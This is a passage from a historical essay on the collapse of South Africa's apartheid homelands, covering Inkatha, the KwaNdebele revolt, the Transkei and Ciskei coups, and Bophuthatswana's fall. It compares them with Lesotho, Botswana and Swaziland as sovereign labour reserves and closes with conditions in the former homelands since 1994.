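After this break, Buthelezi increasingly used his position against other opponents of apartheid. In 1980 Inkatha members fought pupils who were boycotting schools in KwaMashu, the Durban township that Pretoria had added to KwaZulu. In 1983 unions, student groups and civic associations formed the United Democratic Front (UDF), which was close to the ANC and set out to make local government unworkable. Inkatha ran most local authorities in KwaZulu and the surrounding townships, so its members became the UDF's main target there.

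In late 1985 South African Military Intelligence warned Buthelezi of plots to kill him. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, he asked Military Intelligence for help, including a force that could attack. The army then took some 200 Inkatha men to the Caprivi Strip in Namibia, where special forces trained them for six months under the code name Operation Marion. The men learned to use mortars, mines and Soviet-bloc weapons, to kill everyone in a house, and to leave no trace. Their commander, a former ANC guerrilla, told the commission that the purpose was to kill members of the UDF and the ANC.

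Military Intelligence paid the men monthly through an Inkatha official. In 1989 most of them joined the KwaZulu police, and many went on killing under cover of police work. A criminal court later acquitted senior army and Inkatha figures of murder and conspiracy. The TRC, which applied a lower standard of proof, still held both organizations accountable for what the trainees did.

Pretoria got a black force that could fight the ANC while ministers described the conflict as "black-on-black" violence. Biko had expected the government to exploit Buthelezi's speeches, and it came to exploit Buthelezi's organization as well. Buthelezi's refusal of independence remains an achievement, but the same office gave him councils, jobs and a police force, which he protected with Pretoria's help.

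### The KwaNdebele revolt of 1986

KwaZulu was refusing independence, so Pretoria hoped that KwaNdebele, a small territory near the capital that it had formed from 19 white farms, would revive the independence policy. KwaNdebele's cabinet was eager, and officials thought its example might weaken Buthelezi's alliance. But the cabinet could not claim much of a mandate. Ingrid Obery reported in the magazine Work In Progress in 1986 that about 600 of 50,000 eligible voters took part in KwaNdebele's first election, in 1984, and that women could not vote.

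To enlarge KwaNdebele, Pretoria gave it Moutse, a mostly Pedi-speaking district of Lebowa. The most important chief in Moutse warned that this would be disastrous. On 1 January 1986 a vigilante group called the Imbokodo, or "grinding stone", raided two villages there and abducted about 360 people. The vigilantes took them to a hall in KwaNdebele, stripped them and whipped them on a floor covered with soapy water. Some captives endured this for 36 hours. Witnesses told the TRC that KwaNdebele's chief minister, Simon Skosana, and its interior minister, Piet Ntuli, directed the beatings.

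South African police officers in the area had objected to the vigilantes and to giving KwaNdebele control of the police, so Pretoria had good information about the coming revolt. It overruled the officers because it needed the KwaNdebele cabinet's cooperation.

On 7 May President P. W. Botha announced that KwaNdebele would become independent in December. Five days later about 20,000 people met at the royal homestead of the Ndzundza, a leading Ndebele chiefdom. They demanded an end to the Imbokodo and to the independence plan, and called on the cabinet and assembly to resign. When people returned two days later to hear the answer, security forces dropped tear gas on them from a helicopter.

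The opponents of independence had little else in common. Members of the royal family had backed earlier vigilantes and still supported the homeland itself. Young activists, known as comrades, wanted to abolish it. White farmers opposed independence because Pretoria planned to include their land in the new state. Residents of Ekangala, a township that Pretoria planned to incorporate, feared losing their South African citizenship, according to a Black Sash article that South African History Online reproduces.

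The comrades burned politicians' shops and killed people they suspected of belonging to the Imbokodo, often by setting them on fire. In mid-July the whole civil service went on strike. Many employees were not Ndebele, and a pamphlet had told outsiders to go home until the government met the people's demands. The strike paralyzed the administration just as Pretoria wanted to present it as the government of a new country.

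A car bomb killed Ntuli on 29 July. Obery could report only rumors about who had killed him, but a chronology published by the SABC, the public broadcaster, attributes the bomb to the security forces. On 12 August KwaNdebele's government rejected independence and outlawed the Imbokodo. SABC's *Special Report Transcript Episode 31* puts the death toll in KwaNdebele and Moutse at more than 150.

The victory was not secure, and a second struggle over independence followed in 1987. A study from the Centre for Applied Legal Studies covers that struggle, along with court cases over Moutse and women's right to vote. But KwaNdebele never became independent, and it was the first homeland to force Pretoria to abandon an announced independence date.

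### Bantu Holomisa shelters the ANC

Pretoria lost control of the Transkei through the actions of the territory's army. The historian Jeff Peires reconstructed the events in *The Implosion of Transkei and Ciskei* (1992). The army's officers resented the white Rhodesians who commanded them and were angry with the prime minister, George Matanzima, for trying to blame them for a failed attack on the presidential palace in the Ciskei. They deported the Rhodesians in April 1987 and forced Matanzima out in September, after an inquiry exposed his corruption.

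His successor, Stella Sigcau, worried Pretoria by remarking that the Transkei's independence could be reversed. She had been in office for 86 days when the army commander, Bantu Holomisa, took power on 30 December. Peires repeats a report that Kaiser Matanzima, George's brother and rival, had planned this coup from a hospital bed with help from senior South African officials. Kaiser seemed to gain from it, since his supporters filled the new cabinet and the corruption inquiry closed.

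Holomisa broke with Kaiser over who should become paramount chief of the Thembu. Kaiser had driven the previous paramount, Sabata Dalindyebo, into exile for supporting the ANC, and wanted to install his own candidate, but Holomisa blocked him. Pretoria could hardly interfere, because its policy treated the succession as a tribal matter.

In October 1989 tens of thousands of people attended Sabata's reburial, where the ANC flag flew openly in the Transkei for the first time in thirty years. The crowd received Holomisa poorly until ANC leaders told them to support him. That month his government released six ANC guerrillas and announced that it would legalize the organization, more than three months before South Africa did.

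Pretoria first put financial pressure on the Transkei, which received a little over R200 million every quarter as its share of regional customs union revenue. In August 1989 South Africa threatened to stop these payments, supposedly because the Transkei had banned South African sorghum beer. The ban was four years old, and Pretoria tolerated similar ones in the Ciskei and Bophuthatswana. Pretoria also refused to approve raises for the Transkei's civil servants, so Holomisa borrowed from their pension fund to pay them. Peires records several threats to cut off funds but no cutoff. Leaving state employees unpaid might have caused the disorder that Pretoria wanted to prevent.

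In mid-1990 Chris Hani, chief of staff of the ANC's armed wing, lost his immunity from prosecution in South Africa. He moved to Umtata, the Transkei's capital, where Pretoria could not arrest him without violating the independence that it alone recognized. Holomisa let him use government facilities. Rumors spread in South Africa that Cuban soldiers had arrived. Peires thinks these rumors were probably deliberate disinformation.

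That November Craig Duli, a former ally whom Holomisa had dropped from the government, led about thirty men across the border to try to overthrow him. They had been living in a beachfront hotel in East London, a South African port, and called themselves "guests of the South African government". They seized the top floor of the civil service headquarters and waited for help. Holomisa offered to send troops to protect the South African embassy. When the embassy replied that it needed no protection, he announced this on the radio as proof that he had the situation under control. He also warned that his army would fire on anyone who crossed the border. No help came, and Duli died in the fighting.

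F. W. de Klerk, by then South Africa's president, denied any involvement. Peires shows that members of the security forces removed the plotters' papers from the hotel afterward, but could not establish how high the approval went.

During the attack, thousands of Umtata's better-off residents went into the streets and demanded weapons to defend Holomisa. Southall's account of a "collaborationist" middle class had implied that people like these would side with Pretoria. Peires argues that they had seen Kaiser Matanzima as a patron and lost interest in him once he had nothing left to give. They also had not yet had to give anything up to support Holomisa, who had raised official salaries and sent troops to Butterworth when strikes threatened employers there.

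Holomisa's record is the best counterexample to Biko's argument against opposing apartheid from within the homelands. He gave the ANC a legal base and a refuge without needing Pretoria's permission. But he took power in a coup and survived because soldiers backed him, so his success is weak evidence for entering a homeland assembly to oppose apartheid.

### The coups Pretoria reversed and the ones it arranged

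Soldiers tried to take power in all four nominally independent homelands within three years.

| Date | Territory | Government attacked | South Africa's part | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | Transkei | Stella Sigcau | Reported help from officials | Holomisa takes power and later sides with the ANC |
| February 1988 | Bophuthatswana | Lucas Mangope | Its troops defeat the coup | Mangope returns to office |
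| March 1990 | Ciskei | Lennox Sebe | Planned the coup, according to Peires | Oupa Gqozo takes power and soon turns against the ANC |
| April 1990 | Venda | Frank Ravele | Planned the coup, according to Peires | Gabriel Ramushwana takes power and sides with the ANC |
| November 1990 | Transkei | Bantu Holomisa | Let the plotters prepare on its territory | The coup fails |

The South African army quickly put down the attempted coup in Bophuthatswana. Peires believes this was the only homeland coup attempt that South African authorities had not sponsored. Pretoria could still use force to keep a leader it favored in power, but it had more trouble finding reliable replacements for leaders it wanted to remove.

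Sebe had become an expensive embarrassment in the Ciskei. In 1988 he insisted on a 40 percent raise for his cabinet. He was so afraid of his generals that, according to a source in his government, he considered staging a coup against himself to put his son in power. By early 1990 people across the territory were rejecting their ruling-party membership cards. When crowds in Mdantsane celebrated Nelson Mandela's release that February, the Ciskei's police shot at least ten people dead. On 2 March Sebe left for Hong Kong on a trip the South African government had organized, and Gqozo announced a military government two days later.

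Gqozo began well, appearing with Mandela, abolishing the death penalty and reforming the labor laws. Within months a unit called International Research, run by men from Military Intelligence, had moved into his capital, Bhisho. In January 1991 he and the unit lured Charles Sebe, the former president's brother, into the Ciskei and killed him. Gqozo's own officers then demanded that he resign. In February Pretoria took direct charge of justice, finance and state administration, which largely ended the Ciskei's independence three years before it formally disappeared.

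Peires concludes that "government by remote control" failed because Pretoria had relied on individual leaders instead of institutions. If a leader proved too old, corrupt or incompetent, there was no regular way to replace him. Elections might have provided one, but Peires says that when the opposition won most of the seats in Venda in 1978, Chief Patrick Mphephu locked up the winners and the electoral officers with South African help. The remaining option was a coup, and a soldier who had seized power did not necessarily do what his sponsors expected.

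### Schools, exiles and strikes

Pretoria had sent some of its most determined opponents to the homelands. From the 1960s it banished political prisoners to resettlement areas such as Dimbaza, Sada and Ilinge after they had served their sentences. Evans describes how those in Sada and Ilinge helped build an ANC underground that Hani ran from Lesotho. The former prisoners recruited young people through sports clubs and classes. Women hid activists and carried messages and weapons, partly because officials assumed they were only looking after their homes.

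The homelands also opened many secondary schools in their new townships. Pretoria had hoped schooling in the homelands would keep families from wanting to live in the cities, but the schools brought together large numbers of teenagers with grievances and few prospects of work. Pupils in KwaNdebele were among the Imbokodo's first opponents.

Workers from the homelands could also organize. Employers in white areas needed them, so Pretoria could not keep them away from the towns and factories where unions recruited. The contrast between the two Xhosa homelands suggests how much this mattered. The Ciskei lay close to East London's industries and had strong unions. In 1991 the ANC region there had more paid-up members than any other outside the Transvaal. The mostly rural Transkei had no unions before 1989, and severe repression kept the UDF out until about then. Popular opposition emerged there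 only after the army had removed the Matanzimas.

Civil servants became the most damaging strikers. Teachers and nurses demanded the same pay as their counterparts in South Africa. The homelands could not afford it, so Pretoria paid, and each concession gave other employees a reason to ask for the same. Evans thinks these strikes nearly brought state services to a halt in the early 1990s. The strikes also undid the earlier bargain, in which government salaries had helped keep educated people quiet. Once employees expected the homelands to disappear, they had less reason to protect them and were more concerned about their pensions.

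The cost was already high before these raises. In 1987 the Los Angeles Times put South Africa's financial support for the homelands at $1.4 billion a year, in addition to $700 million in loans it had guaranteed. The foreign minister, Pik Botha, estimated that officials misappropriated 5 percent of the money. Repression was also expensive, since governments with so little popular support needed well-paid police and soldiers. Pretoria's defenders said that independence had reduced the burden on taxpayers by encouraging the homelands to develop.

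### Why no country recognized the homelands

Vorster had expected independent homelands to improve South Africa's position abroad. His government looked for partners among African states and published glossy brochures about self-development. But even Israel, which was friendly to the homeland governments, did not recognize them. Mangope tried to build an alliance with Botswana based on a shared Tswana identity, but Botswana's president, Seretse Khama, rejected Bophuthatswana as a "child of apartheid".

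Without foreign recognition, homeland citizenship could not do what Pretoria had designed it to do. Foreign governments continued to treat homeland citizens as South Africans without a vote. They also held Pretoria responsible for what homeland governments did. In 1987 the Ciskei refused visas to a French couple who wanted to visit their son in one of its jails. South Africa at first said that this was the Ciskei's business, but gave in when the French government pressed it.

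Evans warns against treating the homelands' failure as inevitable, since conservatives in Britain and the United States saw them as an alternative to majority rule. The revolt that began in Soweto in 1976, a few months before the Transkei's independence, made that position much harder to defend.

### How much of the pressure came from outside

The order of events casts doubt on Peires's suggestion that the collapse of the homelands may have been a major reason for de Klerk's reforms. When de Klerk legalized the ANC in February 1990, KwaNdebele had refused independence and Holomisa had changed sides, but the other three nominally independent governments were still in place. The coups in the Ciskei and Venda and most of the civil service strikes came later.

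By then Pretoria had faced years of pressure elsewhere. Townships near Johannesburg had been in revolt since 1984, and rent boycotts had ruined their councils. Foreign banks stopped renewing loans in 1985, and the United States imposed broad sanctions the following year. The government declared a state of emergency in June 1986 and detained more than 25,000 people in the first year. Pretoria also repealed the pass laws in 1986, before it had lost control of any of the nominally independent homelands. These pressures are a better explanation for the decision to negotiate than events in the homelands.

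The homelands' own collapse better explains why Pretoria stopped trying to preserve them. After Duli's failure, *Beeld*, a newspaper close to the ruling National Party, called independent ethnic homelands "a lamentable failure". In August 1991, six months after Pretoria took over ministries in the Ciskei, the party's congress decided to abandon the policy. Legalizing the ANC had also given homeland leaders another possible patron. In April 1990, at the ANC's request, six of them withdrew from talks with de Klerk.

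The distinction between inside and outside the homelands is somewhat artificial. A commuter from KwaNdebele could belong to a union in Pretoria and join protests at home, and the UDF drew much of its support in the Ciskei and Lebowa from people who moved in and out of the homelands.

### Bhisho and the fight over the settlement

After giving up the policy, the South African government still hoped in the early 1990s that friendly homeland leaders would reduce the ANC's share of the vote. It had used a similar strategy in Namibia, where covert operations helped limit the liberation movement's majority in the first election. In 1991 newspapers revealed that Pretoria had been secretly funding Inkatha. By then, fighting between Inkatha and ANC supporters had spread to the townships around Johannesburg.

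Formal talks stalled in May 1992. Evans considers the future of the homelands the hardest question in the talks, because homeland leaders wanted to settle the terms of reincorporation before they agreed to it. In June, Inkatha members massacred residents of Boipatong, a township south of Johannesburg. The ANC turned to mass protest, and in September it marched on Bhisho, where activists had long campaigned against Gqozo's repression. His soldiers opened fire on the marchers, killing 29 people and injuring more than 200.

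National ANC leaders had joined this local campaign partly to show their strength to the government, so the killings resulted from the negotiations as well as from Gqozo's rule. The killings also changed the negotiations. Later that month de Klerk signed an agreement with the ANC, the Record of Understanding, over the objections of Buthelezi, his most powerful homeland ally. Buthelezi then formed a common front with Mangope, Gqozo and the white far right, which demanded a federation with substantial powers for regional governments.

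### The collapse of Bophuthatswana and the last bargains

Mangope refused to let Bophuthatswana take part in the April 1994 election. The local publisher Town Press describes how his police had long broken up meetings and beaten detained opponents. From late February, growing numbers of his civil servants went on strike. Green Left's *Strikes cripple homelands* reports that they wanted higher pay and a guarantee that their pensions were safe, while crowds demanded reincorporation and the freedom to campaign.

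In March the police joined the strike and soldiers mutinied. Mangope had asked armed white right-wingers for help, which turned more of his own forces against him. South African troops, who had restored him to power six years earlier, then removed him from office. A police mutiny brought down Gqozo later the same month. The fall of both men broke up Buthelezi's alliance and left him as the last important leader not taking part in the election.

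The strikers in Bophuthatswana brought down Mangope in a few weeks, which the 1988 coup had failed to do, but their circumstances were much better. Pretoria had wanted to keep him in 1988, but by 1994 it shared authority with the ANC through a transitional council, and both needed the election to go ahead. That March, the council also appointed administrators to run Lebowa when the homeland's government could no longer cope.

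Homeland leaders could still gain a lot in these final months. Pretoria transferred land to several homelands, partly to strengthen its allies before the election and partly to leave the next government with less land to redistribute. Politicians and their associates bought state land cheaply. In Venda, Ramushwana supported the ANC but had allowed the privatization and looting of civil servants' pensions. He still became head of the force that was supposed to keep the peace during the election.

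Chiefs also looked to the winning side for protection. Some had opposed apartheid and joined the Congress of Traditional Leaders, an ally of the ANC, in the late 1980s. Others joined as the homelands collapsed, including chiefs in Lebowa who were in conflict with local activists. The ANC accepted them because it wanted rural votes.

Buthelezi held out the longest. His boycott threatened to turn the election in KwaZulu and Natal into a war, and in the last days before the vote the government made a secret deal with him. The deal placed KwaZulu's land in a new body, the Ingonyama Trust, with the Zulu king as sole trustee. This preserved the chiefs' control over who received land, the power that had mattered most to rural families. Inkatha joined the election, and all ten homelands ceased to exist as governments that April.

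## Lesotho, Botswana and Swaziland as sovereign labor reserves

Lesotho kept its government when the homelands lost theirs, although South Africa surrounds it and its people depended on mine wages at least as much as the Transkei's did. Britain ruled Lesotho, Botswana and Swaziland as the High Commission Territories until they became independent between 1966 and 1968. All three sent migrants to South Africa. Comparing them with the homelands helps to distinguish the benefits of international recognition from the harm done by economic dependence.

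Lesotho, then called Basutoland, nearly became part of South Africa, as the Transkei did. The Cape Colony administered Basutoland from 1871, while annexing the Transkei piece by piece. In 1880 it tried to disarm Basutoland and its people, the Basotho, fought back successfully in the Gun War. Britain took over the territory in 1884. The 1909 act that created the Union of South Africa allowed Basutoland, Bechuanaland (now Botswana) and Swaziland to be added later, and South African governments kept asking for them. Britain had promised to consult the inhabitants first, and it never agreed to the transfer.

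Basutoland, like the reserves, went from exporting grain to exporting labor. Murray's *From Granary to Labour Reserve* reports that it exported 100,000 bags of grain in 1873, when the diamond fields were buying grain. An official estimated in 1880 that the Basotho earned £400,000 from grain and only £100,000 from wages and transport work. They had lost much of their farmland to the Orange Free State in the 1860s, and they then lost markets to imported grain, a Transvaal import ban and a Free State tariff. They last exported 100,000 bags of maize in 1928. In 1933, after a drought and the collapse of wool prices, the country imported more than 350,000 bags. The share of its people who were absent from the country rose from 5.8 percent in 1911 to 19.5 percent in 1956.

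In 1963, with Lesotho's independence approaching, South Africa imposed strict controls on a border that people had once crossed freely. Women suffered most, because they could not sign labor contracts in Lesotho. The census counted about 42,000 absent women in 1956 and fewer than 20,000 in 1966, though a narrower definition of "absent" explains part of the drop. South Africa began making foreigners of Basotho more than a decade before it did the same to the Transkei's citizens.

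### Lesotho beside the Transkei

The table compares Murray's figures for Lesotho with the estimates for the Transkei in earlier sections. The figures are from different dates, so only large gaps between them are meaningful.

| | Lesotho | Transkei |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.22 million, including absentees (1976) | 2.62 million residents (1980) |
| Males away | 22 percent of all males, including boys (1976) | Up to about a quarter (late 1960s) |
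| Migrants' wages | Far above domestic output; about 70 percent of average rural household income | R76 million, against domestic output of R68 million |
| Customs revenue | A share set by treaty from 1969 | A share from Pretoria, a little over R200 million a quarter in 1989 |
| Aid | Many governments and agencies, about $64 million in 1979 | Mainly Pretoria, which supplied three-quarters of its funds |
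| Recognition | UN member from 1966 | South Africa only |
| Borders | Its own posts, but every road out crosses South Africa | Its own posts from 1976, and a coast without a working port |
| Citizenship | Valid abroad; foreigners in South Africa | Not valid abroad; foreigners in South Africa, including many who had never lived in the Transkei |

The Transkei's share of males is based on the assumptions that nearly all its migrants were men and that males made up half the population. Lesotho's figure is probably too low. The 1976 census counted about 129,000 absent males, but the mines alone employed nearly 130,000 Basotho the next year, and Murray thought perhaps 200,000 people from Lesotho worked in South Africa altogether. Migration Information Source calls all data on this migration highly suspect.

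Farming was no more of an alternative to migrant labor in Lesotho than in the Transkei. A survey found that crops provided about 6 percent of average rural income, although the prime minister maintained that agriculture supported 80 percent of the population. Murray saw the same decline in farming in the homelands, and he called Lesotho's independence "nominal", the word critics of Pretoria used about the Transkei.

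### Deferred pay and customs as taxes on migrants

A government has trouble taxing citizens who earn their living in another country. Lucas mentions one method, taxes on recruits that the mines or their recruiting agencies collected and passed on to the sending countries. These countries could charge only so much, because the mines paid foreigners and South Africans the same wage, and any charge on top made a man from Lesotho more expensive to hire than a man from the Transkei.

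Lesotho's main method was deferred pay. Under a 1974 law, the mines sent 60 percent of a miner's wages for most of his contract to a state-owned bank in Lesotho, where he could collect the money when he got home. The government later cut the share to 30 percent. The money legally belonged to the miner, but he was in effect forced to lend it to the bank, and it lost purchasing power whenever the interest rate fell below inflation.

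Suppose a man earns R100 a month for a year, and R60 of it goes to the bank each month. By the end he has R720 there, and the average deposit has been in the bank for five and a half months. If interest is five percentage points a year below inflation, he has lost

720 × 0.05 × 5.5/12 = R16.50

or about 1.4 percent of his yearly pay. This is a modest tax, and hard to square with the violence in the compounds when the scheme began in 1975. The men probably cared more about being unable to use most of their wages for months, whatever happened at home. For the government, the scheme provided deposits to lend and made it likelier that people would spend their wages in Lesotho. The Ciskei, where most wages went to businesses outside, had no such hold on its migrants.

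The mining industry also deferred the pay of South African recruits, but in their case employers controlled the interest. It went into the Deferred Pay Interest Fund, which spent it on projects in recruiting areas. Glover and Money (2021) trace the fund from about 1970 to 1990 in *‘Not wholly justified’*. In 1976 the fund gave the Transkei an air terminal at Umtata to mark independence, though most miners probably had little use for it.

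Customs duties were a less visible tax. South Africa and the three territories had shared a common tariff since 1910. South Africa collected the duties, and the three territories together received 1.3 percent of the revenue. After independence they negotiated better terms, and the 1969 agreement replaced the fixed shares with a formula:

payment = 1.42 × common revenue × (country's imports and dutiable output ÷ the whole union's)

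The extra 42 percent compensated the smaller members for high prices, for the tendency of factories to settle in South Africa, and for having no say over the tariff. The compensation went to their governments, although shoppers paid the higher prices that resulted from protecting South African factories. From the later 1970s, a further adjustment kept each country's payment near 20 percent of its imports and dutiable output. At that rate, if a family spent R80 of a miner's R100 on imported goods, Lesotho's treasury would receive R16 about two years later. Customs payments became the Lesotho government's largest source of revenue, and much of that revenue came from imports bought with mine wages.

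The Central Bank of Lesotho's *Emerging Trends* estimates that the further spending set off by miners' incomes brought the country's traders income worth 18 percent of domestic output, raised government revenue by 10 percent and created 1,816 jobs. So much income created very few jobs because shops that sell South African goods do not need many workers.

### Botswana's diamonds

Botswana had the same customs formula as Lesotho. In 1966 it was among the poorest countries in the world, and its government relied on British grants to balance its budget. The next year De Beers, the diamond company, found a large deposit at Orapa. Building the mine, which opened in 1971, required importing a great deal of machinery. Under the formula, more imports meant more customs revenue, so the most money went to the member that was already growing, and Botswana could soon do without the British grants.

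In 1975 Botswana's government raised its stake in the country's diamond company from 15 to 50 percent. A richer mine, Jwaneng, opened in 1982, and diamonds became the main source of government revenue. Botswana had replaced the rand with its own currency in 1976. Lesotho introduced a currency too but kept it equal in value to the rand, which suited a country whose people earned rand.

International recognition gave governments more control over mining. Bophuthatswana, which lacked it, had platinum, but the South African government controlled the taxes on its mines. Botswana's government could write its own mining law and bargain with De Beers over ownership. Lesotho had the same legal powers but little mining to regulate, and its one sizable diamond mine closed in 1982.

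Botswana's migrants had little more job security than Lesotho's. According to Lucas, the mines were turning away experienced men from both countries after 1974. But by then Botswana had another source of income, which it could use to build roads and schools and hire people. Swaziland was somewhere between the two, with better farmland than Lesotho and exports of sugar and wood pulp.

### The UN seat, the exiles and the blockade

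Within weeks of the Transkei's independence in October 1976, Lesotho used its UN seat to complain that border posts between the two territories had been closed to force it to recognize the new state. The Transkei had no way to put its own case at the UN. In December the Security Council condemned South Africa, praised Lesotho for refusing recognition and asked other governments to send it aid.

Aid gave Lesotho some room to refuse Pretoria in other matters. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa tried to bargain with its neighbors over borders and homeland territory. According to The Conversation's *South Africa’s apartheid regime manipulated borders. Today, the effects linger*, Lesotho was unwilling to accept such a deal and Swaziland was unable to, and both internal pressure and international aid affected the outcome. A deal with Swaziland appealed to Pretoria partly because other countries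 recognized Swaziland as a state. If Swaziland had taken over KaNgwane in 1982, its residents would have gained an internationally accepted nationality, which no homeland could give them.

Lesotho also sheltered South African exiles, including Chris Hani. International recognition of its sovereignty did not prevent South African commandos from raiding Maseru, the capital, in December 1982 and killing about 40 people, both exiles and Basotho. Botswana and Swaziland faced similar threats. Swaziland secretly signed a security agreement with Pretoria in 1982 and later expelled many ANC members.

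Lesotho's prime minister, Leabua Jonathan, opened relations with the Soviet Union, China and other socialist states and gave the ANC more support. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded the country, holding up traffic at the border posts until food and fuel ran short. On 20 January the army, under Major-General Justin Lekhanya, overthrew Jonathan. Within days the new government expelled a group of ANC members, and South Africa lifted the blockade.

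Jonathan was already in trouble before the blockade. Africa Portal's *Lesotho's troubled Road* (1986) describes falling support for his party and anger at the cancellation of elections in September 1985. It also reports that his party's armed youth league had been accusing the Paramilitary Force, as the army was then called, of disloyalty. The soldiers had their own reasons to remove him, and the blockade probably determined when they did it. It also made clear to any successor what Pretoria wanted.

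Four years later Bantu Holomisa sheltered Hani in the unrecognized Transkei and stayed in power. By then Pretoria was negotiating with the ANC. A small neighbor's ability to defy Pretoria safely depended more on Pretoria's own situation than on the neighbor's legal status.

Even a defeated Lesotho could sign treaties, however, and in October 1986 its military government agreed to supply South Africa with water from its mountains in return for royalties. The project brought Lesotho international loans and, eventually, a large source of income that did not depend on its people working abroad. South Africa got the water it wanted for its industrial center.

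### Ferguson on "real" and "pseudo" nations

Opponents of apartheid had good reason to call the Transkei's independence a fraud, since it took away people's South African citizenship. But as the anthropologist James Ferguson pointed out in "Paradoxes of Sovereignty and Independence", an essay in his book *Global Shadows* (2006), calling the Transkei a fake nation implied that Lesotho was a real one, which made Lesotho's poverty look like a different kind of problem.

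Critics traced the Transkei's poverty to land laws, pass laws and forced removals, so the obvious remedy was to change who governed South Africa. People in Lesotho were just as poor, for much the same reasons, but their country was classed as "less developed". Aid agencies wrote about its eroded soil, farming methods and lack of resources. They proposed projects inside Lesotho and overlooked South Africa's part in causing its poverty. Ferguson calls this the depoliticization of poverty.

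A World Bank report of 1975, for example, described Lesotho as a traditional peasant society that modern economic development had barely touched, although the country had sold grain to the diamond fields a century earlier and about half its households had a man in the mines. Hobart Houghton made the same mistake about the Transkei, but in Lesotho it became the basis for spending decisions. In a passage reproduced in Thought Provokers' *Constructing “Development” (Ferguson, 1990)*, Ferguson argues that such projects failed by their own standards but reliably enlarged the bureaucracy. He told Gilman and Ticktin, in *Humanity interview with James Ferguson, pt. 1*, that Lesotho's state was "able to control very little", even as it acquired more offices and staff. In much the same way, the homeland governments grew while controlling little.

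The South African government wanted other governments to see the Transkei as they saw Lesotho, and at first this hope was not absurd. Evans cites evidence that Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN secretary-general, encouraged Verwoerd to develop the plan for independent homelands. Other governments refused to recognize the Transkei, which helped preserve Transkeians' claim to a vote, a pension and a home anywhere in South Africa, whereas nobody had a similar claim in mind for the Basotho.

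One reply is that sovereignty changed what people could claim and which leaders they could remove from office. A citizen of Lesotho had a passport that other countries honored and a government that could represent him abroad. Botswana's citizens also had a claim, through their government, to half of a diamond company. Where a government was truly independent, voters could in principle dismiss it without Pretoria's approval.

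Of the three countries, Botswana gave its citizens the most say in who governed them. It held regular elections from the start, though voters did not remove the ruling party until 2024. In Lesotho, Jonathan was losing the 1970 election when he stopped the count and suspended the constitution. The country's next free parliamentary election took place in March 1993 (Coplan 1994, *In a State of Emergency*), so for more than twenty years Basotho had little more success in choosing their rulers than the people of the Transkei did. Swaziland's king banned political parties in 1973.

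Ferguson's argument also does not fully account for local politics. Variant (2008), reviewing his two books, objected that he sometimes overlooks the African elites who profit from the arrangements he criticizes. Jonathan's ministers had their own reason to present Lesotho as a farming nation in need of aid, since they would be spending the money. But they did not set the wages or draw the border, and Ferguson seems right that a national development plan was the wrong tool for addressing either.

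He had suggested in his earlier book that labor unions should coordinate their campaigns across the region. South Africa's National Union of Mineworkers, founded in 1982, did this in part by organizing men from Lesotho and the Transkei together. Its first president, James Motlatsi, came from Lesotho. On pay and safety underground, a Mosotho miner could get more from this union than from his own government.

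### When the mines needed fewer men

In the early 1990s about a third of Lesotho's adult male workforce had jobs in South African mines, according to the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1992*. The gold mines were already cutting back. *Migration, Remittances and ‘Development’ in Lesotho* (Crush, Dodson and colleagues, 2010) puts the number of Basotho mineworkers at 100,000 in 1990 and 46,000 in 2006.

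Mine wages rose so much that total remittances to Lesotho increased, so the average amount per miner must have more than doubled, at least before inflation. In 2006 remittances still equaled a quarter of the country's output. But over half of all households had once had a man in the mines, and now far fewer did, so many villages lost their main income even though total remittances had risen.

The miners who remained were older. A 2005 survey of 1,023 households with someone working abroad found that nearly half of the migrants were over 40 and only 5 percent were under 25. Young men could no longer expect to start work as their fathers had. Crush and colleagues conclude that families without remittances were much worse off, but their survey included only families with a migrant, so it could not measure the difference directly. Even the families with a migrant had little to spare. Ninety percent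 spent remittances on food, and almost three-quarters put none into farming.

More women went out to work instead. Over 40,000, most of them young and single, found jobs in textile factories inside Lesotho. The factories depended heavily on duty-free access to the American market, which the United States granted to recognized African states from 2000. People called these workers the "new miners", but they earned far less than miners. Other women migrated to South Africa, about half of them to clean houses and look after children, for roughly a third of what male migrants earned. Many of these women were widowed or separated and supported a household alone.

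In the mid-1990s, South Africa offered permanent residence to foreign miners who had worked there for years. Migrants had wanted this for generations, but it worried officials in Maseru because Lesotho's government had come to depend on miners' families staying behind, as the mine owners once had. The Central Bank of Lesotho surveyed miners to find out how many would leave Lesotho with their families and how much money they would still send back.

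Crush and colleagues recommended opening the border so that Basotho could work and trade freely in South Africa. At the time of their study, most migrants outside the mines had no work permit. Many women worked on visitors' passes, which they were supposed to renew by returning to Lesotho every thirty days. Those who stayed longer had to pay what people called a "fine" at the border when they went home.

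## The former homelands since 1994

From April 1994, people in the former homelands could live and work anywhere in South Africa and vote for its government, rights that Lesotho's citizens did not have. In *Diagnosing Drivers of Spatial Exclusion*, a Harvard Growth Lab study, Lochmann (2022) cites an estimate that about 43 percent of the population lived in the former homelands at the time. The big cities produced more than half of all jobs.

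The table combines Lochmann's figures for 2014 with 2011 census figures from *The persistence of apartheid regional wage disparities in South Africa* (Mudiriza and Edwards, 2020).

| | Former homelands | Rest of South Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Employment rate, 2014 | 25% | 44–53%, depending on the type of area |
| Share of household income from state grants, 2014 | 41% | 13% |
| Share of household income from wages, 2014 | 31% | 66% |
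| Share of household income from remittances, 2014 | 16% | 6% |
| Share of workers employed by the state, 2011 | 46% | 36% |
| Households with refuse collection, 2011 | 15% | 69% |

In 1970 a typical Transkei household lived on a migrant's wages. By 2014 households there received more than twice as much from state grants as from relatives working elsewhere.

The 2014 figures cover what the surveys called "tribal areas", which probably exclude most towns inside the old homeland borders, so they describe the countryside under chiefs better than the homelands as a whole. Conditions also vary widely. In 2011 only 9 percent of adults in Msinga, KwaZulu-Natal, had jobs, while employment rates in some other former homeland municipalities were up to 50 percentage points higher than in the worst ones.

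Lochmann followed people who had no job and lived in a tribal area in 2008 to test whether joblessness there was due to the people or the place. Among those who left, the chance of having a job rose to almost 60 percent within seven years. That was about the same as for other people outside the former homelands and nearly three times the rate for those who stayed. Movers who found work earned about the same as stayers who found it, so they seem to have left to get a job rather than for higher pay.

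The comparison follows the same people over time, so fixed traits such as ability cannot explain the result. But some people move because they already have a job offer, and some who fail in the city go home again. Lochmann got similar results from a larger sample that should have included more of the people who returned. Job offers are harder to rule out as an explanation. Still, if people from the former homelands lacked the skills employers wanted, they would not have done as well in the cities as everyone else.

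### Wages after allowing for distance

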